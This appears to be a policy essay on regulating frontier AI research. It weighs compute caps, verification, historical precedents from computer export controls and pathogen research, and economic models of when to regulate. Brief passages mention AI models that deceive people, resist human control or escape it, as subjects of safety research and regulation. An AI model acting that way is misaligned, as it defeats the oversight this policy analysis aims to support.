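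The precedents leave much unsettled. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. A federal district court agreed that the program was speech. An appeals court was more cautious about object code, the version written for machines instead of people, and the case ended without a Supreme Court ruling. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind AI models but not the models' parameters.

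The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the closest precedent for keeping AI research secret, because it restricts nuclear weapons information by default, even when private researchers produce it. But its constitutionality is also unsettled. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case as moot.

SB 27 is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge because it mainly limits what companies do with computers. A covered company could still publish any idea it had. Companies might object to the clause on using a model's output, or argue that the monthly reports force them to speak, but those challenges seem much weaker than one against a publication ban.

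Administrative law is a second obstacle for federal rules. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress before it makes decisions of great economic and political importance. An agency couldn't use a broad reading of an old statute to license AI research, so Congress would have to pass a new one. Even then, Mark and Scher worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. They think a system for approving models before release would probably survive a court challenge if its procedures were fair.

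California's emergency office is a state agency, not a federal one, and SB 27 would give it explicit powers. Congress is a more direct threat to the bill. Newsweek notes that the draft Great American AI Act, which could block AB 1, could also conflict with California's other proposed controls on AI development.

### Safety research and universities

Rules against AI research could also stop the work that makes AI safer. Researchers need capable models to study how such models deceive people or resist control. Amodei argues that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models of that time. He thinks they can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two to study them could greatly reduce the risk.

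SB 27 accommodates research quite well. Safety staff could use a new model without waiting, and no university spends $1 billion a year on frontier AI. The treaty would do more damage to research. Academics could keep studying existing models, but a computer science department might have to drop courses and papers on more efficient training.

Safety work is hard to separate from capability work under either approach. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. SB 27 would give companies a reason to label such work as safety, because that would free up compute under the cap.

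In their August proposals, Lifland and colleagues suggest a way to avoid judging each project. A developer would have to reserve perhaps 25% of its compute for "transparent" safety work and publish nearly all the resulting code and output. Companies could label any work safety research, but they would be giving it to their competitors. This is clever, though publishing efficient methods helps everyone else catch up.

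### Would research move elsewhere?

Limits in one country might let another take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A slowdown would preserve the lead for longer than a pause. If American companies have a six-month lead and drop to half speed while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the lead lasts a year.

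Lifland and colleagues reply that the Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If they dropped to three-quarters of their previous speed, the lead would last two years. It is hard to measure how much Chinese progress depends on American progress, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. Lifland and colleagues see domestic limits as a step toward an international agreement. Amodei also wants coordination with China, along with continued export controls.

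Research could also move to startups in the same country. Under SB 27, startups could use a large developer's newest model for AI research without a wait, and their computation wouldn't count toward the developer's cap. A large company could then buy the startup or license its results. Lawmakers could close part of this gap by covering research that a startup does for a large developer, but an independent startup that sold its discoveries later would be harder to cover.

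### Can anyone check?

SB 27 would not require independent verification of the monthly reports until October 2028, 18 months after the compute cap begins. Until then the regulator would have no power of its own to audit companies. Lifland and colleagues consider this too weak and too slow.

The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its compute. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips for research and 100,000 identical chips for customers, so half its chips are used for research. If the customer chips use less precise arithmetic, they might perform twice as many operations per second. Research would then account for 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%, of the company's operations. The company could comply with a 35% cap by counting operations, without changing how it uses its chips. A standard method of counting would fix this fairly easily.

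The deployment lag is harder to check because an AI agent fixing a bug is doing ordinary work if the bug is in billing software but may be doing frontier research if it is in training software. Auditors would need access to internal records and a workable definition to tell the two kinds of work apart. Outside evaluators working inside the company could help, and Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise about pacing.

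In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators would stay independent, because they would earn far less than the engineers beside them and would eventually apply for jobs at the same company. Karpf also points out that the supervisors inside banks, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary arrangements. It applies less to evaluators assigned by a state, as AB 1 would do, though the pay gap would remain.

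Inspectors would have a much harder task under the treaty, because a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. But Scher and colleagues expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the skills for the restricted research. Governments could therefore interview these people, track their employment, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only approved methods.

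These measures might deter a large secret project, which needs many people to stay silent, but they would probably miss a small one. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could run an experiment of 10^20 FLOP in under four hours. A few researchers could test many ideas that way before they needed a training run large enough for anyone to notice.

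## What happened when earlier rules were tied to a fast-moving technology?

US export controls on powerful computers used a numerical threshold, as most frontier AI laws do. US safety rules for gene splicing, and later limits on experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, applied to research long before there was a product to sell. Officials had to change the scope of all these rules, sometimes after a few months and sometimes after decades.

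### Export controls on powerful computers

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports of powerful computers because a rival could use them to design nuclear weapons, break codes or hunt submarines. By the early 1990s an American company needed a licence to export any machine above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like training compute, MTOPS served as a proxy for danger, though it measures a rate rather than a total.

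In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, describe them:

- **Tier 1**, including Western Europe and Japan: no licence needed.
- **Tier 2**, including South America and South Africa: a threshold of 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3**, including China, Russia, India and Pakistan: a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 for everyone else.
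- **Tier 4**, including Iran and North Korea: a licence for any computer, which officials would normally refuse.

The table shows how the threshold changed for civilian buyers in China and Russia. From August 2000 the same number applied to military buyers.

| Announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| February 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
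| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The threshold rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling every year on average. It had to rise because ordinary computers kept exceeding it. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 threshold. The last increase in the table reportedly followed the launch of a new Intel chip. A popular server with 32 of these chips ran at 190,000 MTOPS, exactly the new limit.

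The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, criticised the official case for the 190,000 threshold in *Export Controls* (2002). That case focused on how widely available such computers were. GAO had already complained in 2000 that the administration hadn't worked out which military uses it wanted to prevent at each level of performance. Officials were setting the threshold according to the computer market, and nobody had shown that it still reflected the danger.

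### A test with two bounds

The government had paid for a better method several years earlier. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart argued in *Building on the Basics* (1995) that a valid threshold must lie between two bounds.

The lower bound for the threshold is the speed of the most powerful computer that governments can't keep away from a determined buyer. It depends on how big the machine is, how many the manufacturers make and how many dealers sell it. A threshold below this bound burdens exporters without stopping determined buyers.

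The upper bound on the threshold is the speed at which dangerous uses begin, because a higher threshold would let a hostile government buy the computer it needs for them. Goodman and colleagues found that one group of military research uses, including some kinds of radar processing, started at about 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, for military operations, started at about 10,000 and included detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles.

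Their forecasts show how the two bounds can cross:

| | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Valid thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000 to 5,000 | 5,000 to 7,000 covers both groups of uses |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | About 7,500 | 7,500 to 10,000 covers only the second group |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | None covers either group |

Suppose a regulator had set the threshold at 12,000 MTOPS at the end of the decade. Smugglers and ordinary dealers could supply faster machines, so the rule would have been unenforceable. It would also have permitted sales of 10,000-MTOPS machines, which were fast enough for both groups of uses. Moving the threshold in either direction would have fixed one fault and made the other worse.

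The upper bound can move too. Goodman and colleagues point out that better software gradually reduces the computing power a given task needs, as gains in algorithmic efficiency do for AI. If the lower bound L rises by a factor of a each year and the upper bound U falls by a factor of b, they meet after t years:

t = ln(U / L) / ln(a × b)

The forecasts imply that the lower bound rose by a factor of about 1.33 a year. From 4,500 MTOPS in mid-1995, it would reach 10,000 in ln(2.22) / ln(1.33) = 2.8 years, or by spring 1998. If better software also cut the requirement by a factor of 1.2 a year (an invented rate), the bounds would meet after 1.7 years, in early 1997.

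There can still be a case for controls after the bounds cross, because new military uses may need faster machines. Goodman and colleagues found some that already needed more than 20,000 MTOPS. A regulator can try to control the machines needed for those uses, but it has to give up on the older uses, which by 1995 already included the computing needed to design a basic nuclear weapon.

The 1996 rules only partly passed the test. The civilian threshold of 7,000 was at the top of the valid range, but the military threshold of 2,000 was well below the lowest level Goodman and colleagues thought enforceable. GAO later mistook the top of the range for the bottom and gave 7,000 as the study's limit of enforceability. The study put that limit at 4,000 to 5,000 and rising.

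### What the computer controls missed

Under the 1996 rules, exporters had to judge whether a customer was military. *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers*, a GAO summary, recounts that in 1997 several computers were shipped to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a military user in China without a licence. The computer in China was returned to the United States. After two years of negotiation, Russia moved 16 IBM computers from a weapons laboratory to a commercial centre in the same town.

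Buyers could also link many slower computers, each under the threshold, into a cluster. In December 2000 GAO concluded that clustering had made the controls ineffective at keeping this computing power from foreign militaries. It called MTOPS an "outdated and invalid" measure. The government still kept MTOPS for several more years. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) describes the switch to a new unit, weighted teraflops.

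Goodman and colleagues had recommended reviewing the threshold at least once a year. The 7,000 threshold lasted three and a half years. After that the president changed the licence threshold often, and GAO notes that the August 2000 increase took effect immediately.

A second threshold was harder to raise. After the 1997 sales, Congress required exporters to give advance notice of any Tier 3 sale above 2,000 MTOPS. The president could raise this figure, but had to send Congress a justification and wait six months first. The first increase, to 6,500, took effect in February 2000, and the administration announced the next one, to 12,500, on the same day.

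President Clinton said in January 2001 that he wanted to end the computer controls because no meaningful standard was left, but the statute required him to keep them. The House rejected repeal in 2003 by 217 votes to 207. Meanwhile, the government had a backlog of about 700 inspections of exported computers, including some that were no longer fast enough to need controls.

### Gene splicing after Asilomar

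In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. Some worried that if they put genes from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers publicly asked their colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments.

About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions matched to its estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait.

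The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, which was little more than good laboratory practice, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. They also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on bacteria too weak to survive well outside the laboratory. The required combination depended largely on where the DNA came from. For example, researchers cloning random pieces of primate DNA could use a P4 laboratory with moderately weakened bacteria, or a P3 laboratory with the weakest kind. NIH banned a few experiments, such as cloning the genes for very potent toxins.

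Nobody had yet shown that any of this was dangerous, so the tiers rested on informed guesses. Researchers then tested those guesses and found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. NIH scientists also put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

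NIH first substantially relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, two and a half years after issuing them. By the early 1980s, most recombinant DNA experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions. No known epidemic has come from this work, but that alone can't show whether the original rules were necessary, because the result would be the same if containment had worked or if there had been little to contain. The tests are better evidence because they measured the hazard directly.

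NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines bound institutions that took NIH money, but companies without it could choose whether to comply. NIH also defined the guidelines' scope by technique, which left odd gaps. The guidelines initially covered a laboratory that spliced a harmless gene into a harmless bacterium, but not one that grew an unmodified deadly virus, although other safety rules might apply there. They did not cover DNA made entirely by chemical synthesis until 2013.

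NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace the guidelines, about 50 years after they were first issued, with a policy for all biohazards. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), the draft would add natural pathogens that cause human disease and drop genetically modified plants. It would also let a single member of an institution's safety committee approve some low-risk work that now needs the whole committee's approval, such as research with well-understood cell lines. The comment period closed in October.

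NIH loosened the controls within a few years but took decades to correct what they covered, perhaps partly because researchers had a strong interest in removing unnecessary precautions and much less in extending the rules to new kinds of work.

### Which pathogen experiments count as dangerous?

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Most of it is harmless, but people dispute which experiments could start a pandemic. In *Regulating Dangerous Research*, Yandell dates the controversy to 2011, when scientists announced that they had made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. Researchers working on the virus voluntarily paused their work until January 2013.

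Since then the US government has tried several definitions:

| Policy | Research it singled out |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Seven kinds of experiment with any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins |
| 2017 | Enhancing a pathogen that is likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent |
| 2024 | A much longer list of pathogens and toxins, with a stricter category for pandemic risks |
| 2026 | Work on any biological agent that could have one of seven outcomes and serious consequences for society |

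The 2012 list was clear but left out coronaviruses. The 2017 definition didn't depend on a list, but it required researchers and officials to predict what an experiment would produce. In 2022, NIH rebuked Boston University for not asking permission before altering the virus that causes Covid-19. The Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) notes that the altered virus was less lethal to mice than the original. Even after they knew the result, scientists and officials could therefore disagree about whether the experiment had needed approval.

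The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) concluded that officials could overlook some risky work. It recommended judging an experiment by the pathogen it might produce, whatever method the researchers use. This resembles the argument for regulating AI by capability instead of training compute.

A new policy followed in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) describes it as broader than the old rules but narrower than an earlier proposal. COGR, an association of research universities, complained that it "vastly expands" the agents and experiments that need review. Universities had a year to prepare, but on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump ordered its replacement.

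The University of Maine told its researchers that under the order, NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function work in countries of concern and suspend the rest until a new policy was ready. The order called for that policy within months, but Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed. The policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

### The 2026 definition

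In its new policy, the United States Government (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The definition has two parts. The research must aim at, achieve or carry a "substantial risk" of at least one of these outcomes:

1. Making the agent more harmful.
2. Weakening immunity or vaccines against it.
3. Making it resistant to treatment or harder to detect.
4. Making it more stable or better at spreading.
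5. Changing which species or tissues it infects.
6. Making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it.
7. Recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

It must also be research that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals.

The first part covers a lot of ordinary science. A researcher who adapts a human virus to infect mice for a vaccine test changes which species the virus infects. One who exposes tuberculosis bacteria to a drug to study how resistance develops may produce resistant bacteria. The policy's definition of a biological agent even includes microbes that only spoil food. The policy therefore relies almost entirely on the second part, which depends on a forecast, to separate dangerous experiments from routine ones.

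If an experiment only might have one of these outcomes and serious consequences, an independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. But the policy doesn't define "substantial risk", so it is hard to tell whether an experiment needs review or is banned. An institution that misjudges this and violates the policy can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years.

The federal health preparedness office's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (ASPR, 2026) presents the policy as a "single, clear standard". But Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favors tighter controls, says in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026)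 fears that its broad categories will weaken the response to future outbreaks.

The projects already on hold suggest that this fear is reasonable. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report, 40 projects were suspended in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic.

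NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. One passage of the government's policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180, so the deadline is in either November 2026 or January 2027.

The policy also covers too little. It applies to researchers and institutions that receive or seek federal life-science money. An institution with such funding must also report its privately funded risky experiments, but a company without any is only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that no overarching federal law covers the work the policy leaves out, though one programme controls who may possess certain dangerous agents. The ban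 also excludes most purely computational work. A federally funded team may use software to design a more contagious virus, and the restrictions begin when it proposes to make one.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

AI differs most from the two biology cases in who funds the work. NIH could impose rules on much of American biology by attaching conditions to its grants, and private laboratories were a minor gap. Companies fund nearly all frontier AI development themselves, so grant conditions would miss most of the important work.

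Export officials had to track thousands of computers sold abroad, and some buyers refused inspections. Frontier AI training involves fewer actors, which makes it easier to regulate, since a law has to cover only a few companies. But regulating the use of open-weight models could be harder, because the r

ules may have to cover more people than could ever buy a supercomputer.

A late response also achieves less when a technology is easy to copy. American officials could get a computer back from China because it was a single machine. A pathogen can multiply by itself, so an escape could be worse than a stolen computer, but growing and altering one still takes materials, a laboratory and practical skill. Nobody can recall a published AI model, and copying one takes no such skill.

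Goodman and colleagues assumed that a new kind of computer could no longer be controlled about two years after its launch, or one year for some models. By the same test, an AI ability can no longer be controlled once an open-weight model has it, which has recently happened about three to seven months after the first release of a closed model with that ability. The export threshold doubled each year, and algorithmic efficiency is probably also improving faster than that.

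Project-by-project review would also be much harder for AI. The board for pathogen research should normally decide within 90 days, which may be tolerable for 40 projects that each last several years. An AI team that runs 200 small experiments a week would start about 2,600 in that time.

The gene-splicing case may be the most misleading precedent for AI. NIH could relax its rules because the hazard stayed the same while scientists studied it. The laboratory bacteria of 1980 were no more dangerous than those of 1975, so reassuring test results remained valid. For an AI model, such results apply only to that model with the tools available at the time, and its developer may replace it with a more capable one within months.

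## Is it better to regulate before or after dangerous capabilities arrive?

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge of Aston University described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change its course fairly easily but can't foresee what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. NIH wrote its gene-splicing rules early, when it couldn't yet foresee the harm. American export officials acted late, trying to restrict computers that ordinary dealers already sold.

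Once a government knows enough about a dangerous AI capability to act, it may have only a few months in which acting still helps. A company may not understand a new capability until it has trained a model that has it, and open-weight models with the same capability may follow within months.

Collingridge recommended introducing a technology by trial and error, in small steps and with a flexible design, so that mistakes do little harm and people can learn from them. That is good advice for chatbots in schools, but it helps less when a mistake could lead to an engineered pandemic.

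### The case for acting early

Passing laws and building the agencies that enforce them both take a long time. In their essay on AI governance, *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) point out that a regulator has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and work out how to share sensitive information. They think this takes years, so a government that starts only when the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late. But this is mainly an argument for hiring people and building laboratories, which a government can do without imposing any duties on companies.

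Irreversibility is a better reason for early rules, because a law against dangerous releases can't do much about a model that people have already downloaded. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on entity-based rules and led the writing of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, responded to this concern in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. Ball argued that a government can't be sure of stopping every malicious developer without massive intrusion into private life. Ball would make it easy for most developers to behave well, then rely on intelligence work, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and monitoring for new diseases.

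Several imperfect defences can together provide good protection. But Ball concedes that someone could evade DNA screening by splitting an order into short pieces, and disease monitoring only helps after people have fallen ill.

Early rules also cover fewer companies, so a regulator could get to know each one before dangerous capabilities spread more widely. This makes the rules easier to enforce, but it doesn't make them accurate.

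Supporters of early rules also expect companies to resist regulation more strongly once they have built a business around an unregulated practice. So far, large developers have become less resistant, as OpenAI did over SB 53. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 it was hard to persuade most policymakers and companies that AI needed more than a hands-off approach, and he finds them much more open to the idea now. Smaller companies that build on open models could still become more resistant, since compliance would be more expensive for them.

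### The case for waiting

Ball worries that early regulation is hard to undo and could "bring about the world that we do not want". This caution does not come from doubt that AI will be powerful. Ball gives an 80% to 90% chance of superintelligence within 20 years and considers AI-assisted biological weapons a real threat.

For example, a government might write its rules to prevent AI systems from escaping human control, when the larger problem turns out to be a few AI companies with too much power. If one of those companies were worth $50 trillion, freely available open models might be an important counterweight, but early safety rules could have made them legally impossible. Open models might also be a terrible idea. Ball thinks nobody knows enough yet about the economics of AI to say which is true, and that governments should therefore take only small steps.

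Waiting can also lock things in, because a legislature can't take back a published model. It can repeal a bad law, though it rarely does. So the lock-in argument is strong against rules that would reshape the industry, such as a licensing system, and much weaker against a duty to report incidents. In line with this distinction, Ball opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported the lighter SB 53 in 2025, the latter partly because the new reasoning models were impressive.

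Early rules are also likely to miss their target. Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, a US law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. SB 1047 would have had a similar problem because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the bill's passage, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but they don't easily explain such a large gap.

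Even the prospect of a rule can discourage useful work. Gans (2024), an economist at the University of Toronto, cites a finding that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible. AI companies have more money and face different risks, so the figure may not apply to them.

The best argument for waiting is that early rules are based on poor information, but this holds only if waiting improves the information. Companies have most of the evidence, so a government that doesn't ask them for it may know little more in two years than it does today.

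### When preparation pays

Suppose a danger would cost society 100 units a year while no rule is in force. If the government starts work on a rule when the danger arrives, the rule takes two years and the harm comes to 200. A rule prepared in advance takes effect in three months, which limits the harm to 25. Preparing it costs 20, whether or not the danger ever comes.

Preparation therefore saves 175 if the danger arrives. It pays if the chance of that is higher than 20 / 175, or about 11%.

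But the government may prepare for the wrong thing. If there is an even chance that the prepared rule misses the danger and the government has to start again, the expected saving halves to 87.5, and the break-even chance doubles to about 23%. In general:

p = K / (q × H × (L − S))

Here p is the break-even chance of the danger, K is the cost of preparing, and q is the chance that the rule fits. H is the harm per year, L is the delay in years without preparation, and S is the delay in years with it.

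The formula assumes that a rule that misses its target does no harm. Ball would expect such a rule to obstruct a better one, because officials defend it and companies have already adapted to it. If replacing a bad rule takes a year longer than starting from nothing, a miss adds a loss of 100. This reduces the expected saving by 50, from 87.5 to 37.5.

| Chance that the rule fits | Extra delay if it doesn't | Break-even chance of danger |
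|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 11% |
| 50% | None | 23% |
| 50% | 1 year | 53% |
| 50% | 1.75 years or more | Preparation never pays |

The government could also wait until it has a better idea of what to cover. Suppose the danger has a 40% chance of ever arriving, and another year of research would raise the chance that the rule fits from 50% to 90%. Preparing now has an expected net benefit of 0.4 × 87.5 − 20 = 15. The expected net benefit of waiting depends on how likely the danger is to arrive within the coming year, if it arrives at all. It is about 26 if that chance is 30%, and 10 if it is 60%. The two options are equal at about 50%.

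A government has to consider a rule's scope when choosing its timing. A broad rule is safer to write early because it is more likely to cover whatever capabilities arrive, but it will also burden more harmless work. A narrow rule needs better information, which takes time to get.

The example leaves out dangers that do most of their harm at once. If an engineered pathogen escapes in the first week, a rule that takes three months to arrive is almost as useless as one that takes two years. The rule for a danger like that has to be in force beforehand.

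### How long laws take

The first frontier AI laws took between about one and seven years to go from proposal to enforceable duties.

| Law | Proposed | Duties apply from | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 4.3 years |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6.7 years |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year |
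| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 years |
| Illinois SB 315 | Under debate by early 2026 | Start of 2027 | About 1 year |

The EU's duties for high-risk AI were due to apply in August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

The figure for SB 53 slightly understates the delay. Wiener introduced its predecessor, SB 1047, in February 2024, so California took nearly two years to get a frontier AI law. The example's two-year delay is therefore realistic, but a three-month delay would require a regulator that already had the necessary powers, as American presidents did over the licence threshold for computer exports.

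Legislating slowly helped the EU in one case. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added them later, largely in response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. If the EU had finished the law in a year, it would have missed a major development in the field.

AI can change a lot during even the fastest of these processes. When researchers published the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached roughly 85%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND. That improvement took nine months, while SB 53 took twelve to go from introduction to taking effect.

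Progress could soon be faster. The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. It gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Without an urgency clause, AB 1 probably won't be in force by then, so these forecasts imply a roughly even chance that such AI would arrive before the bill takes effect.

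Forecasts like these change a lot. Sarma and colleagues recorded in early 2026 that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the group's *AI 2027* scenario, had moved an estimate for human-level AI from about 2027 to about 2030. The November update then made the group's dates much earlier again. Sarma and colleagues consider specific dates the least reliable kind of evidence about AI timelines and trust trends in computing power and investment more.

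Governments can still decide whether to prepare without knowing the precise date. In the example, the break-even chance of a serious danger is 11% to 23%, as long as a bad rule is easy to replace. Many forecasters who disagree about the year would put the chance higher than that.

### What economists recommend

Economists studied the timing of regulation long before frontier AI existed. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) considers a government that can ban a pollutant now or wait ten years to learn how harmful it is. The government has a reason to wait because companies can't recover the money they spend complying with a ban, but it also has a reason to act now because some of the pollution is permanent or nearly so.

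In Pindyck's example, a ban costs $2 billion and has expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favors it. But after ten years the government will know whether each ton does $10 or $30 of harm a year, and it will want the ban only in the second case. By waiting, it has an even chance of never spending the $2 billion. At a 4% discount rate, the expected saving is:

2 × (1 − 0.5 × e^(−0.4)) = $1.33 billion

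The extra pollution costs $1.24 billion, so waiting is slightly better. If the pollution clears at 1% a year instead of 2%, the cost of waiting rises to $1.49 billion and the government should act at once.

A published AI model resembles pollution that never clears, which strengthens the case for acting early. Pindyck also assumes that a ban takes effect as soon as the government chooses it, so allowing for a two-year legislative delay would further weaken the case for waiting.

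Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous, if some industries couldn't give it up afterwards. In their model, each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If a disaster is coming, it arrives at a yearly rate λ, so each year without one multiplies the odds that one is coming by e^(−λ). For example, if the chance starts at 20% and λ is 0.5, two years without a disaster reduce it to about 8%.

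Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be slow at first and speed up later. Faster progress is usually a reason to adopt more slowly, because the possible damage grows with the technology's abilities. They also suggest that where regulators can't set a separate tax for each industry, it may help to keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

This result depends on people learning about the danger just by waiting. Gans instead assumes that some harms only show up in real use. In that case, according to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of the study, there is no reason to delay adoption and some reason to speed it up, because faster adoption reveals the harms sooner. But Gans says this works well only if people can undo the adoption or fix the problem afterwards.

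Each assumption seems right for some harms. Schools probably can't find out how chatbots affect learning without letting students use them. But companies can test in a laboratory whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems, and it would be foolish to find out by releasing it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from using a technology and from waiting. In their model, a company may know more than the regulator, and it either gains more from success than society does or suffers less from failure. They prove that a speed limit gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company knows. Under this limit, the regulator caps how far the company may scale up the technology by each date and adjusts the cap as it learns, but the company can always go slower. The company would do so because waiting might reveal a problem before it's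 too late to stop, and society benefits from that caution too.

Under certain conditions, this is also the only policy, among those with the same guarantee, that a regulator would never later want to replace. But the regulator must be able to measure how far a technology has scaled. For AI, the obvious measure is training compute, which tracks danger less well each year.

Testing before release is another way to learn. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) recommend that a regulator choose between immediate release and a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. They argue that a tax on expected harm would work less well because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each developer believes. Trials also carry some danger, as OpenAI discovered in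 the Hugging Face incident.

### What the extra time buys

Delay reduces the danger only if people use the time to make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines a regulator who must write a rule before knowing how productive safety research will be. The scenario runs from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, that transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, with both figures based on the AI Futures Project's judgments.

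The regulator in Gan's scenario promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe at or below about 1%. It also promises that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival can't take the lead. Without new safety research, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the risk ceiling, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. With all of the company's compute devoted to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months.

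That fits within the 30 months available. But if safety research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, and the regulator could not keep both promises.

Under Gan's main plan, the company does safety research first and develops new models afterwards. This loses less time than it seems to, because the company's compute doubles every six months. After a year's wait, the original development schedule needs only an eighth of the company's compute instead of half, and most of the rest can go to more safety research. If the research is only just productive enough for the plan to fulfil both promises, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service.

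Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so these percentages aren't predictions. A government can't responsibly promise both a low risk and a short delay without evidence that safety research works, but it could start collecting that evidence now.

### From transparency to binding tests

Amodei's position has changed as the dangers have become clearer. In the June 2026 essay that accompanied Anthropic's framework, Amodei says the company expected AI to bring serious risks as early as 2023 but didn't know what form they would take or how to test for them. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which would produce evidence for better-targeted laws later. By June, Amodei thought Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability had shown that stronger rules were needed, and called for mandatory testing and a power to block releases.

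Even then, Amodei didn't want lawmakers to act before the evidence justified it, and thought stricter measures could wait until AI resembled nuclear weapons material more than aircraft. By September, Amodei was calling on companies to improve their models more slowly.

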